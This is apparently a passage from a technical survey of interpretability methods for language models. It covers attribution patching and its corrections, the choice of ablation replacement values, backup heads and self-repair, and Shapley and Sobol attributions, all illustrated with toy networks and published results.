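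One cause is saturated attention. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to a query or key have almost no effect, but replacing it completely may redirect the attention. If only one key varies, the attention weight is exactly a sigmoid function of the match between that key and the query, so this is the sigmoid example inside a real model. The fix is to recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key and use gradients only from there on:

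estimated change = (new attention weights − old attention weights) · gradient on the attention weights

For all queries and keys together, this costs less than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues fix this with GradDrop. They block the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one extra backward pass per layer. GradDrop can also inflate the score of a component whose effects do cancel, but measuring the exact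 effects of the top-scoring components would reveal this.

In their tests on Pythia models, the original method found most of the important components with less compute than the alternatives, and the attention fix improved it further. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They also propose patching random subsets of the low-scoring components to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking missed.

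### Measuring and correcting the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error in general instead of looking for particular failures. They write the difference between the true patching effect and the first-order estimate as

error = ½ · δᵀHδ + Φ

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. The first term is the curvature along the direction of the patch, and Φ is everything of higher order. In the sigmoid example, the curvature term is −0.044 and the remainder is −0.439.

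H depends on the whole network after the component. Using only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function takes less computation, but Zhang and Wang found it a very poor substitute. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local value produced errors of more than 750 per cent, worse than making no correction. In the sigmoid example, all the curvature comes from what happens to the component's output afterwards, so the component itself could be linear.

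They say earlier fixes, including those of Kramár and colleagues, use only local curvature. This seems a little unfair to the attention fix, which recomputes a nonlinear step that follows the query or key. They left that method out of their numerical comparison because it scores smaller units.

The correction adds ½·δᵀHδ to the first-order estimate. A model's full Hessian, H, would be enormous, but software can compute Hδ directly by differentiating the gradient a second time. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the change into K steps, as in the two-step sigmoid calculation. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/K².

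The next table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, and in the facts task it completes factual statements.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
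| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The correction works well for GPT-2 and for Llama on the names task. In Pythia-410M, one step overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual statements, all the methods leave large errors. Integrated gradients become exact as the number of points grows, so an error of 41 per cent means either that ten points are too few to follow a sharply bending path or that something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the measurements.

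Correcting attribution patching's estimates can change which components a researcher notices. One GPT-2 head that helps detect repeated names ranks 7th by activation patching but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. With the correction, it ranks 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score to identify untrustworthy estimates. It is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

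R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |first-order estimate|)

An R well below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound. In the sigmoid example, R is 0.044/0.015, or about 3. This correctly indicates a problem but understates it, because the actual error is about 33 times the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of those were that far off. The score was much more accurate once the researchers set aside the quarter of components whose activations changed least.

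The paper recommends correcting only the flagged components, and reports that on GPT-2 this achieved 97 per cent of the improvement with 28 per cent of the computation. But computing R requires δᵀHδ, and the one-step correction is just half of that quantity. So flagging should save work only when the next step is a multi-step correction, which takes more computation, or when a researcher can reuse flags from earlier prompts. The paper counts the one-step correction as two backward passes per head per prompt. By that count, activation patching would take less computation, since it needs only one forward pass per head, and it is also exact.

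### Learning the errors from exact measurements

Exact measurements of some components can also help correct the estimates for others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) proposes Guided-AP, a method that relies on two regularities. The errors for many components have the same sign on a single prompt, and each component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task.

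For a single prompt, Guided-AP first applies attribution patching to every component. It then sorts the components into eight groups by the size of the estimate and measures a few from each group exactly. It adds the median error in this sample to the estimate for each unmeasured component. If the errors are −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.04 and 0.5, for instance, the median is −0.03, and an estimate of 0.10 becomes 0.07. The size of the one large error doesn't affect the median. Guided-AP uses the rest of the budget to measure the components with the largest estimates.

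The researchers tested this on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer. They compared it with a strong alternative that uses the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. Average error was 17 per cent lower than with the alternative on the names task, 20 per cent lower on subject–verb agreement and 26 per cent lower on factual completion. The reductions were 11 to 24 per cent in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-32B.

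The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the error increased in eight of nine tests and almost doubled on the Gemma names task.

These gains are of little use to someone who only wants to rank components. Guided-AP and the alternative both found nearly all of Gemma's ten most important neurons. The correction adds the same number to the estimate for every unmeasured component, so it doesn't change their order unless the researcher ranks them by absolute value. It is more useful when the size of each effect matters, for example in estimating how much influence lies outside the top few components.

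To estimate average effects over many prompts, Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component from calibration prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error in the estimated average effects of attention heads by 75 to 79 per cent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, relative to uncorrected attribution patching, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. These figures aren't comparable with the 17 to 26 per cent above, which had a different baseline. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would save as much computation as calibration required after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

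The learned correction didn't always help. It raised the error by 52 per cent on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B and gave no clear gain on subject–verb agreement. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they took their calibration measurements on prompts where the estimates were large, and a head's error may be different on other prompts. They also found no clear evidence that correcting the averages helped to find the ten most important heads.

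### The metric remains a choice

Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the result of activation patching, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, depends on the chosen intervention and metric. Suppose a model gives the right answer a logit of 3, a particular wrong answer 1 and a third token 3, and that one component contributes 1 to the logits of both the right and wrong answers. Removing the component changes the three logits to 2, 0 and 3. The logit difference between the right and wrong answers is still 2, so the component has no importance on that metric, but the probability of the right answer falls from 47 to 26 per cent.

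Both results are exact, but a researcher can't use the gradient or the curvature to decide which metric to care about. Someone looking for the components behind deceptive answers would first need a metric that tracks deception, because otherwise the ranking would be wrong however precise the estimates were.

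## Ablation effect as a measure of importance

Ablation directly measures the effect that gradient methods estimate, so it has no approximation error. However, the result depends on which value the researcher chooses to replace the component's activation, and for a typical component of GPT-2 that choice can change the result ninefold.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the ablation effect as the performance of the ablated model minus that of the intact model. For a component A, it amounts to

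Δ(A) = average over inputs x of L( output on x with A replaced by a, normal output on x )

where a is the replacement value and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for L. Another option is the loss on the correct answers. A component that shifts the model's predictions without making them better or worse on average has an effect on the first metric but not on the second.

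Component D of the toy network shows how much the ablation effect depends on a. It adds min(D, 1) to the output. D is 5 on the first input and 0.4 on the second, so the component normally adds 1 and 0.4. Let L be the squared change in the output.

| Replacement | Value given to D | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.58 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 0.18 |
| Random input | 5 or 0.4, equally often | 0.18 |
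| Contrasting input | 0.4 on the first input, 5 on the second | 0.36 |
| Best constant | 0.7 | 0.09 |

### Zero, mean and random replacements

Zero ablation requires no data. Attention heads and MLP blocks affect the model only by adding to the residual stream, so zeroing one is the same as deleting it, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Zero ablation therefore shows an engineer what would happen if the component were removed. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, used it partly for this reason and partly because the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

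But zero is an arbitrary value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. Zeroing a neuron that acts as a bias can hurt the model's performance even though the neuron's output is the same for every input. Zero would be a more natural choice in a model trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat zero as a missing signal. Li and Janson add that dropout also encourages components to duplicate each other's functions, which makes it harder to tell what each one contributes.

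Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a sample of inputs. This keeps the constant part of the component's output and removes only the variation, so it tests whether the model uses that variation. The researcher must decide which inputs to include in the sample.

García-Carrasco and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation by pruning GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, for the single task of predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. They worked backwards from the last layer and removed each component whose ablation changed the predictions by less than a threshold. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by at most about 20 per cent before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, one pruned model kept all the MLP blocks but only two heads, with fixed vectors replacing the other 142. It was 33 per cent smaller than the original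 and got every validation example right.

Averaging can also leak information. Li and Janson take a separate mean at each token position, but their prompts differ in length, and only the longest prompt reaches the last position. The mean there would be that prompt's own activation, so they pool the late positions.

Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. The component does produce this value, whereas it may never produce the mean. The test measures how much the model depends on the activation matching the current input. It requires a pool of inputs, and usually several draws per input to average out the randomness.

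The result also depends on how similar the inputs are. Li and Janson found relatively low damage on prompts that all follow one template ("The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18"), but relatively high damage on the names task, whose prompts have several sentence structures. In the names task, the replacement at a given position often comes from an unrelated word, so it can disrupt the model for reasons that have nothing to do with the names.

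### Activation patching

Replacing a component's activation with its activation on a carefully matched input avoids most of this mismatch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of finding the components that help a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", patches the activations from that run into the Colosseum run one component at a time, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris".

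This test identifies only the components that carry the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so a component that detects English will score about zero, even if the model depends on it heavily. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would instead identify the components that detect language.

Patching can also run in the other direction. Heimersheim and Nanda call it noising when the researcher puts an activation from the contrasting prompt into the normal run, and denoising when a normal activation goes into the contrasting run. Suppose a later component works only if it receives the right signals from two earlier components, A and B. Noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B's signal is still wrong. If either signal is enough, noising A leaves the behaviour intact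 and denoising A restores it. Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Neither shows that the component is the only mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that other pathways may be able to produce the same change.

Activation patching is a poor first test for a component of unknown function, because the researcher must choose a behaviour to study before building a matched pair of inputs. Without knowing what a head does, the researcher can't tell which contrast would change its activation, so a low score may only mean that the pair used the wrong contrast. Trying many contrasts helps, but no list covers everything a head might do.

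Some behaviours don't allow matched pairs. Li and Janson compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one place, so patching would put the activation for "a" where the activation for "city" belongs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers during training, recommends zero ablation when no contrasting pair is available. It also warns that zeroing can push the model into states it doesn't normally enter.

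Patching also removes less information than the other methods. The contrasting prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement still carries some information about the current input. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation, as opposed to a total ablation, in which the replacement is independent of the input.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson argue that replacing a component's output can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes whatever the component conveyed about the current input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may contradict the other components and produce a combination that later layers never received in training. They want a measure of importance to capture deletion and as little spoofing as possible.

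They illustrate the difference with a model that chooses between two labels and relies entirely on one component. The version here is adapted from their example. Suppose the model normally gives the correct label a probability of 99 per cent. If it loses the component's information and handles the loss sensibly, it gives each label 50 per cent, and the divergence from its normal output is 0.64. If it receives the activation for the other label, it gives the wrong label 99 per cent, and the divergence is 4.50. When both labels are equally common, resample ablation inserts the wrong activation half the time, so the average divergence is 2.25. About 70 per cent of that comes from misleading the model rather than from withholding information.

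Optimal ablation, their proposed solution, replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L( output on x with A replaced by a, normal output on x )

This measures how well the model could do without the component's information about the input. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. For an attention head, they fit the constant before the head's final matrix, so the constant can only write to directions of the stream that the head can reach. They also don't ablate the first token, because its activation is the same for every input. The first token often carries massive activations, so zeroing components there could do damage unrelated to the input.

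They prove that no total ablation can do less average damage than using a* on every input. A total ablation chooses its replacement value independently of the input, so its average damage is a weighted average of the damage each possible value would do if used on every input. That average can't be lower than the smallest damage from any single value, and a* is defined as the value that does the least damage.

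Always setting component D to 5 raises the average squared error by 0.18. Always setting it to 0.4 raises the error by the same amount, so picking between the two at random does too. The best constant, 0.7, raises it by 0.09. D's mean of 2.7 does worse than 0.7 because it is above the cap and counts as 1. If the output were linear in D, the mean would be the best constant under squared error. Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear models.

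The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation but not activation patching, where the replacement depends on the input. It also assumes the exact optimum, which gradient descent only approximates. Even the best constant may pass some incorrect information to later layers. If a component's output is normally strong and exact, there may be no neutral value that later layers would process as "unknown".

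### The test on GPT-2

Li and Janson measured the ablation effect of all 156 heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the names task. For activation patching, they replaced the names in each prompt with other random names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with activation patching | Average damage | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
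| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Activation patching | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

For the median component, optimal ablation does a ninth as much damage as zero ablation and a third as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson conclude that the older methods mostly measure spoofing.

The methods agree better on the order of components than on the size of their effects. For the median component, mean ablation does about three times as much damage as optimal ablation, but its rank correlation with activation patching is only 0.08 lower. A researcher who only wants a shortlist therefore gains less from optimal ablation than the last column suggests. Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation brings a larger improvement and takes far less work than switching from mean to optimal.

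Optimal ablation and activation patching also disagree in the table. They do nearly the same damage for the median component, but the average damage from patching is more than eight times as high. So they must differ greatly on a minority of components, probably ones that matter a lot for the task. Activation patching inserts specific wrong names, which may be a form of spoofing. It is a reasonable measure of importance for this task, but not a definitive one.

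Li and Janson also compared ablation methods on circuits. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best they found with optimal ablation had 32 per cent less loss than the best found with activation patching and 62 per cent less than the best found with mean ablation. They also tested the circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for the names task. When they measured loss with optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29 per cent less loss than the hand-built one. With the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84 to 85 per cent less. If the hand-built circuit does contain the important parts, the result from optimal ablation is more plausible. But optimal ablation also fits a constant to the task for every component it removes, which may explain some of the lower loss.

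They used the method to study factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. They hid the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restored the original output of a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer this recovered. Hiding the subject with a fitted constant separated the layers more sharply than hiding it with random noise. The best group of five attention layers recovered 42.6 per cent at the last token with the constant and 20.2 per cent with noise, while the average for a range of apparently unimportant groups was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise.

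### Newer and larger models

In *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried optimal ablation on GPT-2 and on Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a newer but still small model. They scored connections by attribution patching with three kinds of replacement. The first three columns show how far the resulting circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score about 0.7. The last column shows how well the scores picked out the true connections in a model trained to contain a known circuit, where 1 is perfect.

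| Replacement | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Contrasting input | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Contrasting inputs did best in the first three columns, which Mueller and colleagues expected because they also used contrasting inputs to evaluate the circuits. In the last column, where the answer is known, contrasting inputs came last by a small margin. Optimal ablation clearly beat mean ablation only on multiple-choice questions. This result for optimal ablation is weaker than Li and Janson's, though the comparison tests gradient estimates rather than exact ablation effects.

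Work on larger models has mostly compared zero ablation with mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples. Zero ablation of five random heads lowered performance by about 6 per cent. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that zero ablation was more damaging and more variable in its effects in Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but removing the circuit the paper had selected still did the most damage on average.

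The top of a ranking can also stay the same when the ablation method changes. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), which divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components, the first MLP block ranked first for factual recall whether the replacement was zero, the mean or an activation from another prompt. Weaker effects are less stable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone, to look for backup heads, which take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation.

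The evidence that optimal ablation scores single components better than mean ablation still comes mainly from GPT-2. The choice of replacement value matters less for a few dominant heads than for the many components with small effects.

### Is the least damage the right target?

Someone who wants to know what the model depends on as it stands may object to optimal ablation. Zeroing component D has an effect of 0.58, and replacing it with the best constant has an effect of 0.09. Li and Janson would attribute the other 0.49 to spoofing. But the toy network relies on D to add about 0.7 on every input, and its output is wrong without that contribution. Zeroing D therefore removes a constant the network needs, more than it gives false information about the input.

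Massive activations are a real example. Setting four of them to zero ruined LLaMA2-7B, while setting them to their averages did no harm, so their optimal-ablation score would be close to zero. That score correctly reflects how little information they carry, but an engineer who relied on it to delete them would ruin the model unless they added a constant bias in their place.

The best constant also depends on the inputs. Suppose a head outputs 5 on English text and −5 on French text. On English prompts alone, the best constant is 5 and the head scores zero. On a mixture of both languages, no constant matches the head's output on every input, so the head may score as important. Mean ablation also misses output that is the same on every input. Li and Janson's scores for the names task therefore leave out anything a component contributes equally to every prompt in that task.

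Li and Janson themselves raise another concern, that a constant chosen to minimise damage might activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But researchers have found backup heads in GPT-2 on the names task, so spare mechanisms do exist in at least some cases. Backup heads can also respond to zero or mean ablation, but optimal ablation carries a particular risk because its fitting process favours whichever constant makes them compensate most.

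The objection is sound for pruning and for predicting what happens when a component fails. It is weaker for finding out what a component computes, because the damage from removing a constant doesn't show how the component responds to different inputs. The two scores are most informative together. High damage from replacing the component's output with zero, but low damage from replacing it with the best constant, suggests that the model depends on a steady contribution from the component. High damage from both suggests that the model uses the component's information about the particular input.

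### The cost of testing every component

Ablation needs a separate run for each component. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives the number of evaluations for heads as the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. If one run over a set of prompts takes a second, the 1,024 heads of Pythia-2.8B take about 17 minutes. At the same speed, the 307,200 neurons that OpenAI tried to explain would take three and a half days. Ablating a component can't affect the layers before it, so reusing their saved activations cuts the time roughly in half.

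These figures apply to zero and mean ablation. Mean ablation also needs one extra pass over the sample to compute the means for all components, and activation patching needs one extra pass over the contrasting prompts. Resampling with ten draws takes ten times as long. Optimal ablation takes far longer, because each component needs its own round of training. If fitting a constant took 1,000 steps, each taking about as long as three ordinary runs, the 1,024 heads would take about five weeks on the same hardware. Mueller and colleagues report that exact activation patching and optimal ablation become impractical as models grow.

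Exact ablation is therefore practical for layers, MLP blocks and heads in most open models, and for a shortlist of neurons chosen by gradients. For larger sets of components, the computation required may force researchers to use fewer prompts, which can cancel the benefit of exact measurement. When Mueller and colleagues tested connections in Qwen on the names task, exact patching produced circuits with a gap of 0.49, compared with 0.15 for attribution patching. They suggest this could be because exact patching took so long that they had to use fewer examples for it.

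## Components that stand in for each other

Even exact tests that remove one component at a time can miss a component's contribution when another component can replace it. In the toy network, removing B lowers the output by 0.1 and removing C leaves it unchanged. Removing both lowers the output by 3, from 4 to 1, because max(0, 0) is 0, whereas their individual scores add up to only 0.1. D ranks first when each component is removed alone, although B and C together supply three-quarters of the output.

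### Redundancy and compensation

In the toy network, C outputs 2.9 whether or not B is present, and the maximum passes that value on once B is removed. This is redundancy, which is already present in the intact network. In compensation, a component changes its output after the network is damaged. Suppose C instead outputs max(2.9 − B, 0) and the network adds B and C. When B is 3, C is 0 and the sum is 3. When B is removed, C rises to 2.9, so the sum falls only to 2.9.

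Ablation gives the same results for both networks: 0.1 for B, 0 for C and 3 for the pair. To tell the networks apart, a researcher has to record C's activation before and after removing B. In the compensating network, C outputs nothing until B is removed, so measuring the size of C's activation in the intact network also fails to show that C matters.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the best-known example while tracing how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. To check whether they had missed other heads that did the same job, the researchers mean-ablated the three name movers, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

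They then looked for heads that now directly affected the answer, and named the eight most influential "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like the original name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two mostly copy the wrong name.

A circuit can match the model's behaviour and still leave out such backups. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one works. Either circuit alone matches the full model, so the match doesn't reveal the other. Wang and colleagues therefore also test how a circuit responds to further damage. For every set K of components in the circuit, they want

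| F(circuit without K) − F(model without K) |

to be small, where F is the average logit difference. If the proposed circuit is only one of the two parallel ones and K is all of it, the circuit fails while the model still works, which exposes the omission.

Their own circuit of 26 heads, including the eight backups, passed this test when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst K found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 in the intact model. So even a circuit checked for backups can respond quite differently from the model when damaged.

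### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found compensation in a much larger model, a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is the amount it adds to the logit of the model's answer without passing through later layers, and compared it with the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer. Without compensation, the drop should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation also disrupts later layers that use the missing output. The drop was smaller for most layers and prompts.

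"The Hydra Effect" resample-ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all later layers. In its examples, removing an important attention layer made a later attention layer write more strongly towards the answer. The paper named this effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the answer's logit, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The contribution of each response varied with the depth of the ablated layer, and for ablations at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of the response came from the MLP blocks.

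Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes backup behaviour. Self-repair also occurs in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about names are narrow tests, and removing a whole layer is a drastic one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define

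self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in the later layers of several models, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it overshot, and removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

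Part of the repair involves no backup component. A head with a large direct effect tends to write in the same direction as other components, so removing it shrinks the stream, and the final normalisation then scales everything else up. If normalisation divides the stream by S before ablation and S′ after, and no later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

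Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so the 2 per cent rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Among the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M contributed most, the rescaling went in this direction for 91 per cent with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They treat this estimate as a rough guide because the ratio behind it is unstable when the direct effect is small and they had to cap it between 0 and 100 per cent.

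A few neurons often did much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last layer restored at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases tested. But which neurons do the repair depends on the text. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of tokens, so a fixed list of backup neurons would miss most of the strongest repairers.

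Rushing and Nanda also found that GPT-2's backup name movers sometimes move names in the intact model, on text outside the names task. So "backup" describes what these heads do on one kind of input. Testing the heads on a wider set of inputs might reveal their importance without damaging the model.

Some researchers argue that self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would still rank near the top after losing a large fraction of their scores. This holds when repair is partial, but it is little help on the names task, where removing all three name movers together lowers performance by only 5 per cent.

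### Substitutes and counterweights

If removing an earlier component makes a late MLP block stop lowering the answer's logit, the block was offsetting that component rather than standing in for it. Suppose a component P adds 1 to the metric and, in response to P, a later component N adds −0.7, for a total of 0.3. Removing P also brings N's contribution to zero, so the metric falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The difference is the 0.7 that N no longer subtracts, though it can look as if N repaired that much of the damage.

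Joint ablation distinguishes the two cases. Removing P and N together has an effect of 0.3, the same as removing P alone. Removing B and C together has an effect of 3, far more than removing either one. A gap between a component's direct effect and its ablation effect is therefore not enough to show that the model has a spare component.

Counterweights account for a good part of the repair on the names task. GPT-2 has two "negative" heads that write against the names they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much each later component's contribution changed after the name movers were ablated, and attributed 39 per cent of the total repair to these two heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues more generally that what looks like self-repair is opposition already present in the intact model. On the names task, seven heads followed the relation it predicted between the size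 of the intervention and the response, and all seven were counterweights.

Substitutes are easier to find after the components they replace are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes GPT-2's three name mover heads, then scores the other 141 heads by how much their importance grows. This identifies the eight documented backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.60 when each head is zeroed on its own. The test somewhat favours the method, because Wang and colleagues chose those eight heads for their influence after the same three were removed. The method also requires knowing which heads to remove first.

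### Sharing out credit with the Shapley value

Someone without a suspected set of partners could instead give each component a share of the credit that reflects every possible combination. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint venture, does this. Start with all components removed and put them back one at a time in some order. A component's contribution is the change in the metric when it goes back in, and its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

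φ_i = average over orders of [ v(components before i, plus i) − v(components before i) ]

Here v is the metric when only the listed components are present.

In the toy network, B adds 3 if it comes before C and 0.1 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so B's value is (3 + 0.1)/2 = 1.55. C adds 2.9 if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, so its value is 1.45. D always adds 1, and A always adds 0.

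| Component | Drop when removed alone | Gain when added alone to an empty network | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 3 | 1.55 |
| C | 0 | 2.9 | 1.45 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1.1 | 6.9 | 4 |

The Shapley values add up to the full output, which is 4. The removal scores leave out most of what B and C contribute, and the gains in the third column include that contribution nearly twice.

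An exact calculation needs the metric for every subset of components. The toy network has 16 subsets, while the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers therefore sample random orders and average the results. One order takes as many runs as ablating every head once, but gives only one noisy estimate of each head's contribution. In the toy network, B's contribution is either 3 or 0.1 depending on the order, so it would take about 3,400 random orders for the gap of 0.1 between B and C to reach twice its standard error. Pairing each order with its reverse removes all of this noise in the toy network, because B then comes before C exactly once in every pair. Larger networks have more complicated interactions, so pairing may not remove all the noise there.

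Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2020, applies Shapley values to the neurons of image classifiers, with accuracy as the metric. It reduces computation by identifying only the highest-scoring neurons, so it can stop sampling a neuron once its score is clearly above or below the cutoff.

The main objection to Shapley values is that they average over damaged models that nobody runs. The formula gives the same total weight to each possible number of missing components. For one of GPT-2's 144 heads, only about a tenth of the weight falls on models that lack fewer than 15 of the other heads, and half falls on models that lack at least 72. A network missing half of its heads may produce nonsense, and a head's effect on such output is little evidence of its role in normal operation. Removing one head also creates an artificial model, but it is much closer to the original.

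Shapley values also don't show which components interact, or whether those components can replace each other or need each other. If E and F are both 1 and the output is max(E, F), setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. If the output is min(E, F), setting either one to 0 reduces the output to 0. E and F have Shapley values of 0.5 in both cases.

Testing sets of components directly gives a clearer answer but soon becomes impractical. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small would take about three hours at one second per test. Testing all 178 million sets of three in a model with 1,024 heads would take more than five years at the same rate.

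### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the output instead of its value. They come from a branch of statistics that studies how uncertain inputs affect a model's result. Suppose each component's activation X_i varies independently and Y is the output. The first-order index is the share of variance that X_i explains by itself:

S_i = variance of (average Y given X_i) / variance of Y

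The total index is the share that remains, on average, when every other component is fixed:

T_i = average of (variance of Y given all the other components) / variance of Y

The total index includes X_i's interactions with other components, so the gap between the two measures how much those interactions matter.

For example, let B and C each independently be 3 or 0 with equal probability, and keep D constant. The maximum of B and C is 3 in three-quarters of cases and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 1.69. The maximum averages 3 when B is 3 and 1.5 when B is 0. The variance of those two averages is 0.56, so B's first-order index is 1/3. B makes no difference when C is 3 but causes a variance of 2.25 when C is 0. The average over the two cases is 1.125, which makes B's total index 2/3, so half of B's influence depends on C.

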